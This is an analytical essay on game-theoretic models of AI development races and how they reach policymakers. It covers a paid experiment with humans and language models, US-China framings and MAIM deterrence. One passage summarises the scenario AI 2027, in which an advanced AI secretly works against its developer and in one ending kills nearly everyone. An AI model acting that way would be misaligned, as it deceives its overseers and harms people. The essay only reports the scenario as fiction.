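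The two sides turned out to see the payoff matrix differently. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines it by three conditions that hold for both sides: each prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, each considers disarming while the other arms the worst outcome, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

Suppose that A has the preferences of the coordination game but thinks that B has those of a prisoner's dilemma. A's real ranks come first in this table, followed by the ranks that A imagines for B:

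| The race as A sees it | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A thinks arming is B's dominant strategy, so it expects B to arm whatever happens. A therefore arms too, and gets 2 instead of 1. If B has the same preferences and makes the same mistake about A, B also arms. Both end up with their third choice, although each would have been happiest if neither had armed. Each can take the other's new weapons as proof that it was right about the other's preferences. An observer who saw only the weapons could not tell this from a real prisoner's dilemma.

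Telling A the truth about B may not end the race. B still thinks A wants an advantage, so B will keep arming out of fear, and A has to arm in response even if it understands why. Schelling's householder and burglar face the same problem.

The usual advice for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, to copy the other side's last move, also works badly here. If both sides follow it and both start out armed, they stay armed unless one holds back without waiting for the other. In an experiment, Plous (1987) compared plain matching with matching that followed a period of unconditional cooperation. By 1993 he was recommending a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which would limit the loss if the other side did want the upper hand. Warnke had proposed something similar for the United States in the 1970s. Trachtenberg and colleagues, who found no case in which American restraint had led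 others to hold back, would expect this approach to fail.

The idea of a perceptual dilemma is stronger than the evidence for it. A senator can easily say in a survey that he wants mutual disarmament, because the answer is respectable and commits him to nothing. Officials can also say different things in private and in public. McNamara's private advice to Kennedy in 1962 was very different from his later public speech about the arms race. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins for the people who controlled Soviet weapons. Public declarations are no better as evidence, because a government that wants the upper hand has every reason to say that it wants peace.

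Plous conceded in 1993 that both countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. He claimed only that a perceptual dilemma had become the better model. If he was right, preferences can change during a single rivalry, and a survey of them can go out of date.

Plous's later evidence included surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. But when other researchers surveyed Australian federal parliamentarians and members of the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents more often saw the superpowers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual one. The groups differed, but many respondents thought both countries were aggressive and that nuclear war was not unlikely. These answers can't settle which dilemma the superpowers faced, because they show only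 how Australians saw them, and outsiders can share the misperception that Plous described.

### A race for two pounds

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by setting the payoffs and paying them in money. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished. Han, whose funding for the experiment came from the Future of Life Institute, also led the earlier work on when governments should regulate a race.

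Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

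Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Within a single round, these payoffs make a deadlock, because unsafe development is the dominant strategy and two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. The risk of a setback changes the game as a whole. Consider players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, and let m be the maximum risk. Two safe players get 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two unsafe players expect 68(1 − m) each. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6(1 − m), and the safe one gets 5.4. For the three groups, this gives:

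| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Both players choosing safety is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − m), which requires a maximum risk, m, of about 0.52 or more. Both choosing unsafe development stops being an equilibrium when 68(1 − m) falls below 5.4, at a maximum risk of about 0.92. The same experiment can therefore produce most of the games in this literature. The game is a deadlock up to a maximum risk of about 0.13, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 0.52, and a coordination game from 0.52 to 0.92. Above 0.92, safety is the dominant strategy.

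The groups at 60% and 90% were thus both in a coordination game, but coordinating on safety was harder at 60%. There, a player should choose safety only if at least 68% sure that the other player will, while at 90%, being 3% sure is enough.

These thresholds apply only to players who make the same move every round. A player who makes one unsafe move and then copies the opponent will finish half a step ahead of one who is always safe, with very little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe, always playing safe was no longer an equilibrium in any group. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria were unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium was tit for tat starting with a safe move. This is partly because the loser can earn more than the winner in this experiment. Over nine rounds at 90%, a tit-for-tat player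 facing an always unsafe one finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, while the winner's expected payoff is only 11.8.

With or without the copying strategies, players should have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this as their main comparison in advance. Their other registered prediction, that people who accept more risk in a choice between gambles would also develop less safely, failed too. The group at 10%, which they added after seeing the first results, chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time.

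Players who played unsafe at the highest risk level were making a strange choice if they cared only about money. A player who was unsafe in every round and won would lose everything nine times out of ten. Some may have miscalculated, some may not have thought hard because only two pounds was at stake, and others may have wanted to win for its own sake. Even an experimenter who sets the payoffs doesn't fully control the players' preferences.

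Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in the 338 participants for whom they had complete data. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move.

Falling behind, which gives the paper its title, had a weaker and less consistent association with unsafe choices. In the paper's most detailed regression, if both players had just chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step by which a player trailed. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and no longer significant when the player's first move was left out. If the player had just made an unsafe choice, the association reversed, and being ahead went with more unsafe development.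 This is hard to interpret because unsafe moves also put players ahead. In the preregistered kind of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, neither the opponent's last move nor the player's position was quite significant. Fernández Domingos and Han present all these results as exploratory associations, not causes.

The effect of falling behind, if it is real, fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take risks because they can't win otherwise, and the one by Stafford and colleagues, in which followers may gamble to catch up. Players' responses to their opponent's last move resemble tit for tat, which gives some support to models in which one side's restraint depends on the other's. But the experiment doesn't test whether rivals will slow down to avoid a disaster that would hit both, as most models of restraint assume, because its setback hurt only the winner.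 The players were also strangers who couldn't talk, and 44% of them came from South Africa. Role-playing exercises with officials use participants closer to the people whose preferences matter, but have no real stakes.

### The same race with language models

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, which would make experiments like this one far cheaper. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human players.

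Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and Google's three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it didn't behave much like people. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences of moves into eleven groups of similar ones, and people appeared in every group. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's fell into two groups, both of which began with safe moves by both players.

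The language models also differed in what they responded to. The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of people and of Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, and the maximum risk best predicted those of two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which was closer to the theory than people's choices were. An evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread quickly, predicts 99% unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. To match the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that success hardly affects which strategies spread, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

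A short description in the prompt could outweigh the payoffs. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive liked to take. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they raced. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led, but with the boldest descriptions it made them more often when it led than when it was last.

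It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 17%. They did not give this test to the seven models in the comparison. A government using language models to forecast a rival's actions could get very different forecasts by changing the model or one sentence of the prompt, even if the payoffs stayed the same.

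### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China can't set the payoffs, so they have to infer each government's preferences from its policies and statements, or from what they think any great power would want.

An essay on the website China-US Focus describes the two countries' dealings over AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that American policy has gone from braking under President Biden to accelerating under President Trump, putting national interests ahead of shared ones. This shows what Washington does, but not whether China would keep racing if the United States stopped, which is what distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues at RAND also left that question open, because they gave both countries the same payoffs and did not separately estimate how much Beijing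 wants to be first.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any agreement on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. His claim about China is plausible, and it agrees with the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the state that is behind needs a stronger reason to pause. But the claim rests on China's position in the race, and any country in second place might feel the same. It also doesn't imply a prisoner's dilemma, because a government could reject a pause that preserves its rival's lead and still prefer a pause on equal terms to winning.

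An earlier article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the closer such a contest is, the more sense a truce makes. If both countries get transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power survives. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, racing is worth q, a country's chance of winning, so the country should prefer a truce if it values parity at more than q. In an even race, q is 0.5, and a country even slightly averse to gambling its survival would accept a truce. If its chance of winning were 80%, it would accept only if parity were worth more than 0.8 to it. The argument relies on "rational geostrategic self-interests", so it applies to China only if Chinese leaders value parity at more than their chance of winning. It also implies that the United States will be harder to persuade than China for as long as it believes it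 has a large lead.

Others think the two countries are already in a coordination game. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, in which the "stag" is partly the gains from trade and partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or deploying AI recklessly in a conflict. The comparison is probably right for trade and mistakes, where neither side gains much by acting alone, but it applies less clearly to AGI, where a lone lead might be worth a great deal. The two countries may be in a coordination game over accidents and a prisoner's dilemma over who builds the most capable system.

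In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) apply the argument to frontier AI itself and argue that mutual restraint on its development is the rational choice for each state. That could be true in a coordination game if each country trusts the other, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each can catch and punish cheating in time, and both conditions depend on what inspectors can detect.

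A claim about what is rational for China may not describe what Chinese leaders want, because it assumes that they see the dangers of frontier AI roughly as Martin and Kelly do. In RAND's model, two rational governments can have preferences that match different games if they assess the risk differently.

Official statements offer some evidence of how Beijing sees the danger. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the declarations that Plous reviewed, their statement is weak evidence because it didn't commit either government to giving anything up. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down, though they still had plenty to discuss. This reluctance to slow down would be expected in either a prisoner's dilemma or a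 coordination game without trust.

### Adoption, AGI and the missing finish line

Some observers think China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about winning the race to AGI that American models describe. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a podcast episode from June 2026, discusses why the two countries have adopted different AI strategies. The best evidence that China puts adoption first is the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for how widely people and firms will use AI by 2027 and 2030. Because the plan directs officials and money, it is stronger evidence than a summit statement. But it doesn't rule out an interest in AGI, and Chinese companies may have different aims from the government. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, says openly that it is pursuing AGI.

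If the adoption view is right, the two countries have different payoffs. In RAND's example, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 10, and a head start raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Suppose the United States values coming first at 80 more than coming second, and China values it at only 20 more. A head start is then worth 16 to the United States and 4 to China. China would hold back if the United States did, but accelerating is the United States' dominant strategy. Holding back alone doesn't reduce the danger in this model, so once the United States accelerates, China gains 4 by accelerating too, and both countries race. If China had to spend more than 4 to keep up, it would let the United States race alone.

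Other critics, including the political scientist Heather Roff in 2019 and the defence analyst Paul Scharre in 2021, have rejected the label "AI arms race". Scharre argued that military spending on AI didn't fit the usual definition of an arms race, which requires unusually rapid increases in arms. He still worried that countries would cut corners on testing if they believed they were in a race. His argument is based on military spending and purchases, so it is little help in judging what Chinese leaders ultimately hope to gain from AI. It also concerns military AI, and a race between companies to build AGI might not show up in defence budgets.

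Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, think people are so preoccupied with who is winning that they don't ask basic questions. They compare the alarm over Sputnik in 1957 with the American reaction to DeepSeek's model in January 2025, which the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said people were calling AI's "Sputnik moment". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026) replies to him in *The Race to What?* with some of those basic questions, asking which capabilities the leading country would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a model would turn into military domination. He also thinks Amodei's argument neglects manufacturing, energy and alliances, among other things.

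These questions are about the first-mover advantage, which most race models treat as a single number. If a lead lasts only a few months and decides nothing, that number is small. If there are separate contests in chips, models, weapons and industrial use, a country can lead in one and trail in another, and no single payoff matrix describes them all. But a race model requires only that rivals *believe* coming first matters, so doubts about the advantage will change the game only if the competing governments share them.

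Bauschard also agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Much of the debate shares this view, but it doesn't help identify the game, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game and a deadlock alike. The games differ in where each government ranks mutual restraint: above a lone lead in a coordination game, below a race in a deadlock, and between the two in a prisoner's dilemma. Most public argument about the race concerns only how bad it would be to lose.

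Plous's idea also applies here, but only if the American and Chinese governments would both prefer mutual restraint and each thinks the other wants to dominate. In that case, better evidence about the other side's aims could change either government's policy. If officials in Washington would rather have a lone lead than mutual restraint, learning that Beijing is peaceful would only make the lead look easier to get. American preferences therefore matter as much as Chinese ones, and Chinese analysts have to infer them from the same mixture of policies and speeches.

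Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that could work without answers to these questions. She argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, so the pact would combine shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. A penalty of more than 6, if it were certain to be imposed, would remove the temptation and leave a coordination game, in which the warning signs could give each side the confidence it needs. If the countries were in a coordination game from the start, the penalty would be unnecessary but harmless as long as both complied. In a deadlock, the pact would fail because neither government would want to sign it.

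## How do AI race models reach decision-makers?

A proposal such as Wagman's pact matters only if someone in government takes it up, and few officials read the race models that could help them judge it. In *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) asked senior American national security officials what they found useful in social science. Avey and Desch found contact details for 915 people who had served under President Clinton or either President Bush, and 234 completed the survey. The average respondent had spent 24 years in government, and 59% said policy making was their main responsibility.

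Only 4% of respondents considered formal models very useful to policymakers, compared with 66% for area studies, the study of particular countries and regions. Avey and Desch noted in a later summary that formal models were the only method that more than half rated "not very useful" or "not useful at all". TRIP (2018), a research project at the College of William & Mary, put the same question to a second group in late 2017 and early 2018. This time 625 officials took part, including some who worked on trade and development. In the table, "not useful" combines the two lowest answers.

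| Method | Very useful, 2011 | Not useful, 2011 | Very useful, 2017 | Not useful, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 3% | 48% | 15% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 3% | 53% | 5% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 30% | 36% | 16% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 45% | 7% | 47% |
| Formal models | 4% | 59% | 10% | 52% |

Formal models did slightly better in the second survey, but the mix of officials was different, so it is unclear whether anyone had changed their mind. A third survey doesn't resolve this, because it had no question about methods. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) wrote to 3,579 officials and 291 responded, a rate of 8% compared with about 25% in 2011. Officials who answer professors' questionnaires probably think better of academic research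 than those who don't. Even so, only one in five of those asked for their main sources on international affairs included academic articles or books among their three choices.

These surveys have other weaknesses. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015) points out that the 2011 respondents were fairly senior and came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, although junior staff are often the ones who take up research. It also reports on 75 research requests that the State Department had sent to universities. Of these, 84% were for descriptive, historical or qualitative work, and none were for a formal model. But undergraduates were going to do the research, which may explain why the department asked for nothing more technical.

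Officials can also dislike a method and admire the people who used it. When Avey and Desch asked for examples of useful social science, at least six respondents named Schelling. One praised his and Howard Raiffa's work on game theory and systems analysis, while another dismissed research from the "rational choice" school as "irrelevant if not nonsensical". When asked how social science arguments related to their work, 13% of respondents said the arguments applied directly, 69% said they provided intellectual background, and 19% said they helped provide a common language. Most of this use is conceptual. Symbolic use is also possible, since 80% of the officials in TRIP's survey thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic research as external support for a policy.

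If a race model influences officials, they have probably encountered it in a form other than an academic paper. In 2017, 42% of officials called think tank reports a very important source of information, compared with 19% for journal articles and 7% for academic books. More than half said lack of time was a very significant obstacle to using academic work, and 45% said the same of its being too abstract, but only 11% said so of its being too quantitative. Anyone presenting a race model to these officials has to make it short and concrete, but the conditions under which its result holds are usually long and abstract.

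### RAND's model and its summaries

RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, now has a centre devoted to AGI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre uses research, games and meetings to help decision-makers prepare for the technology. Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depending on the size of the danger, came out of this centre. They wrote it for policymakers and general audiences, and described it as "mathematically neutral" and an objective way for policymakers to discuss the race.

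Officials who disagree about how large the prize or the danger is can each enter their own values in the model and see what follows. But Abraham and colleagues chose its structure, in which exactly one country develops AGI, neither country can decide not to build it, and coming first is better than coming second. They list the last assumption among those that future work could change, because a follower may be able to learn from the leader's efforts.

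That change would reverse the result. If coming second were worth more than coming first, accelerating would lower a country's payoff whatever its rival did, and both would hold back even if AGI carried no danger. An official who thinks a country gains most by adopting AI cheaply after someone else has invented it won't find that view in either of the model's two games.

Shorter summaries leave out more of the model's conditions. In the preface, Abraham and colleagues write that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until governments design ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. The model doesn't estimate the prize or the danger, so this is their judgement about the current rivalry, not a result they derived.

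RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an item in a newsletter for "policy people", is shorter still. It explains that the United States and China could race, or could decide that the risks outweigh the first-mover advantage, "opening the door to cooperation". In the model, however, both countries racing is still an equilibrium after they decide this, so Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation will work only if each country can verify what the other is doing. The newsletter mentions neither point, and someone who read nothing else could conclude that agreeing AGI is dangerous would be enough for the two countries to cooperate.

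### Commissions and legislators

Experts can also reach officials through advisory commissions, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips.

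Those recommendations rested on assessments of Chinese strategy, investment and talent, not on solving a game-theoretic model. They agree with the basic model of Armstrong and colleagues that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But in that model, the leader takes more care because it no longer fears the follower. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a follower that falls behind may gamble on an unsafe system. A recommendation to stay two generations ahead includes neither condition.

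The commissioners also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This advice suits a coordination game, in which a visible first step can build confidence. A commission can recommend trying to win in one area and cooperating in another without saying which game it thinks the rivals are playing in either.

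Legislators also meet the modellers' colleagues in person. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting on AGI where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions. Foster is a physicist and Lieu has a degree in computer science, so both could follow a race model better than most other members of Congress.

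The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could endanger global stability. They thought the risks would emerge as AI systems gained stronger abilities, rather than at a single milestone, and acknowledged that the concept of AGI is contested. Most race models need a finish line to define a winner. If risks and advantages both arrive gradually, a prize for coming first poorly describes what the rivals are competing for. The meeting is good evidence that people who work on race models have access to Congress, but the participants' view fits those models badly.

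### Learning by playing

Some officials learn about AI races through role-playing exercises. *Intelligence Rising* describes one such workshop, run by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and meant for present and future decision-makers. Players act as American and Chinese leaders, their advisers and the heads of AI companies. They choose what to develop and how to treat their rivals over several simulated decades.

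*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 of these games in four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the technology. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

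Players can do things that most race models leave out, such as stealing a rival's work, making a side deal or misjudging what the other team wants. They also experience falling behind without knowing a rival's plans. But a game can't show them how dangerous a real race would be, because its designers decide how much risk haste creates. In RAND's model, whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on that level of risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also relied on facilitators' observations, and facilitators who know that a game is about races may notice and remember races more readily than other behavior.

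Press coverage left out much of this caution. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) opened with the claim that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. A game whose rules make rivals compete can illustrate that alarm but can't validate it. Players also negotiated agreements, which are as much a part of the findings as the races.

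RAND runs exercises on a larger scale. Participants in its "Day After" games act as senior American officials, and a simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an emergency and a step towards a future transformed by AI. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions in a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players at a time. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

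For policymakers with little time, a two-hour crisis simulation may be easier to fit in than reading a report, and is probably easier to remember. Schelling used the same method with Kennedy's advisers in 1961. But an official who leaves convinced that the government is unprepared has learned about crisis management, and not necessarily about the incentives that started the race.

### Books, essays and a scenario

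Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, summarised its results in his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), in a boxed passage about teams that cut safety to win. This is the most direct path from an AI race model to a wide readership, because Bostrom had worked on the model. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, more than a year before he helped to found OpenAI. But most of the book concerns how a superintelligent machine might behave and whether anyone could control it, so a reader's enthusiasm for it doesn't show that the short passage on the model made an impression.

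*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, spread the opposite emphasis. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and thought the United States had to stay well ahead of China. He argued that a comfortable lead would give the country time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and make its systems safe. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essays that September, a few weeks before her father won a second term as president.

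Aschenbrenner's argument agrees with the basic model, except that the model takes the lead as given, whereas he recommended that the United States create one. China could respond by increasing its own effort, in which case both countries would spend more and the lead might not grow. It could also attack the American project, the danger that Katzke and Futerman emphasised. And a country that has won a comfortable lead may prefer to use it to get further ahead.

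Vice President JD Vance is probably the most influential known reader of any of these works. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published the month before. In the story, the leading American company discovers signs that its most advanced system is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it presses on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and humans keep control.

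Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on if the United States stopped. This fear of holding back alone fits a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game equally well. Vance did not say what he would prefer if China paused too.

The interview shows that *AI 2027*, a story about a race, reached one of the most powerful people in the American government within weeks. But the scenario shouldn't be credited with Vance's view, because two months before it came out he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Judging by what he said in the interview, the scenario gave him an example of a dilemma he had already partly resolved.

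Assumptions are also harder to see in a story than in a payoff matrix. *AI 2027* presents the gap between the rivals, the warning signs and the consequences of each decision as events in a plot, so a reader can't easily change one and see what happens to the rest. Its published supplements explain the forecasts, but a busy official is more likely to remember the endings.

### Deterrence under a familiar name

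In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offered governments a theory modelled on nuclear deterrence. All three writers could expect policymakers in Washington to listen. Eric Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. In January 2025, he had placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war.

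Hendrycks and colleagues named their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that a state trying to gain complete dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of its system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to gain such dominance. They also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

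The name was well chosen for its audience, because officials need far less explanation of an argument that starts from mutual assured destruction than of one that starts from a payoff matrix. In the 2011 survey, 99% of the officials had heard of mutual assured destruction, and 56% of those who answered a further question said that it influenced their work. Only 21% knew the "expected utility" approach to foreign policy of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who uses formal models. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who modelled the race to AGI.)

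But MAIM requires states to notice a project early, judge it dangerous and stop it before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Suppose a state gains 100 if its project succeeds and loses 50 if rivals stop it. On average, the state gains by trying unless the chance of being stopped is at least two thirds. If rivals have an 80% chance of detecting the project and a 75% chance of stopping what they detect, their overall chance of stopping it is 60%, which is too low to deter the attempt.

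The rival's threat to attack must also be credible. Suppose a completed project would mean a loss of 100 for the rival, and an attack would stop the project three times in four but carry an expected loss of 15 from the risk of war. If the rival thinks the project has a 10% chance of success, attacking prevents an expected loss of only 7.5, which doesn't justify the risk. If it thinks the chance is 50%, attacking prevents an expected loss of 37.5, which does justify it. The threat therefore becomes credible only when the project looks likely enough to succeed, which may leave little time to stop it.

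*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects both racing and this kind of deterrence, points out that sabotage could itself lead to military conflict, and that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In the example, if the expected loss from war rose from 15 to 50, the rival would no longer gain by attacking, even with a 50% chance of success. A state that doubted the threat would go ahead with its AI project, and a rival that attacked anyway could start a war.

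Katzke and Futerman had earlier treated the danger of attack as a reason to agree not to build superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a source of stability. Which conclusion is better depends on whether states can keep sabotage limited. The Cold War offers little guidance on this, because neither superpower regularly attacked the other's laboratories to deter it from developing a weapon.

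Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. They recommend clear rules about escalation, openness about data centres and building them far from cities, and they count defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems that have no neat technical solution. But their confidence varies across the document. They write in the introduction that such deterrence "could emerge", in the executive summary that states are "already approaching" a similar dynamic, and in the abstract that the theory "already describes the strategic picture". Most people read the abstract first, and an official who reads only that will see the strongest claim without any of the precautions.

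They complicate the message further by advising governments to build up their own AI as fast as is useful for national strength while deterring any rival from attempting dominance. A rival's intelligence service would have to tell a build-up for national strength from an attempt at dominance, when both use similar chips, engineers and data centres. This is the security dilemma again, and a state that guessed wrongly might attack a project that was no threat to it.

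### An official assessment

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a large international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition illustrates the race with a company that may lose customers if it delays a release. This version leaves out the equilibrium, enmity and finish line found in game-theoretic models, but keeps the uncertainty about how well voluntary safety measures work.

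Agreement among experts can influence officials, as an experiment in TRIP's 2017 survey showed. Officials were told that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States, and 27%, 56% and 77% respectively said this would make them more likely to support it. An assessment that represents the view of a whole field might therefore persuade officials who would ignore any single model. But race modellers disagree about whether openness, more computing power or a longer lead makes a race safer, so a panel could not honestly report a consensus on those questions.

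Officials can encounter the assessment's contents without reading it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, based on the assessment's 2026 edition. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. The assessment had already simplified the research, and the exercises simplified it further, to the question of how a government should respond to a risk. Playing a minister in such a crisis gives officials little occasion to ask why developers were rushing.

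### Who pays for the work

Critics say that one network of donors funds much of the research and many of the people who bring it to government. In late 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies, as well as work at RAND. Critics in the article feared that this would shift attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes and might favour the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the literature on AI races began, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several later modellers worked.

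One of the early public grants to RAND, of $5.5 million, was for a technology policy training programme and a research fund that Open Philanthropy said would help produce information policymakers need. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023) and later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million. These four grants alone total $24.5 million. Matheny could spend them as he chose, and none was specifically for the race model. But Abraham and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, among the donors who helped pay for their research.

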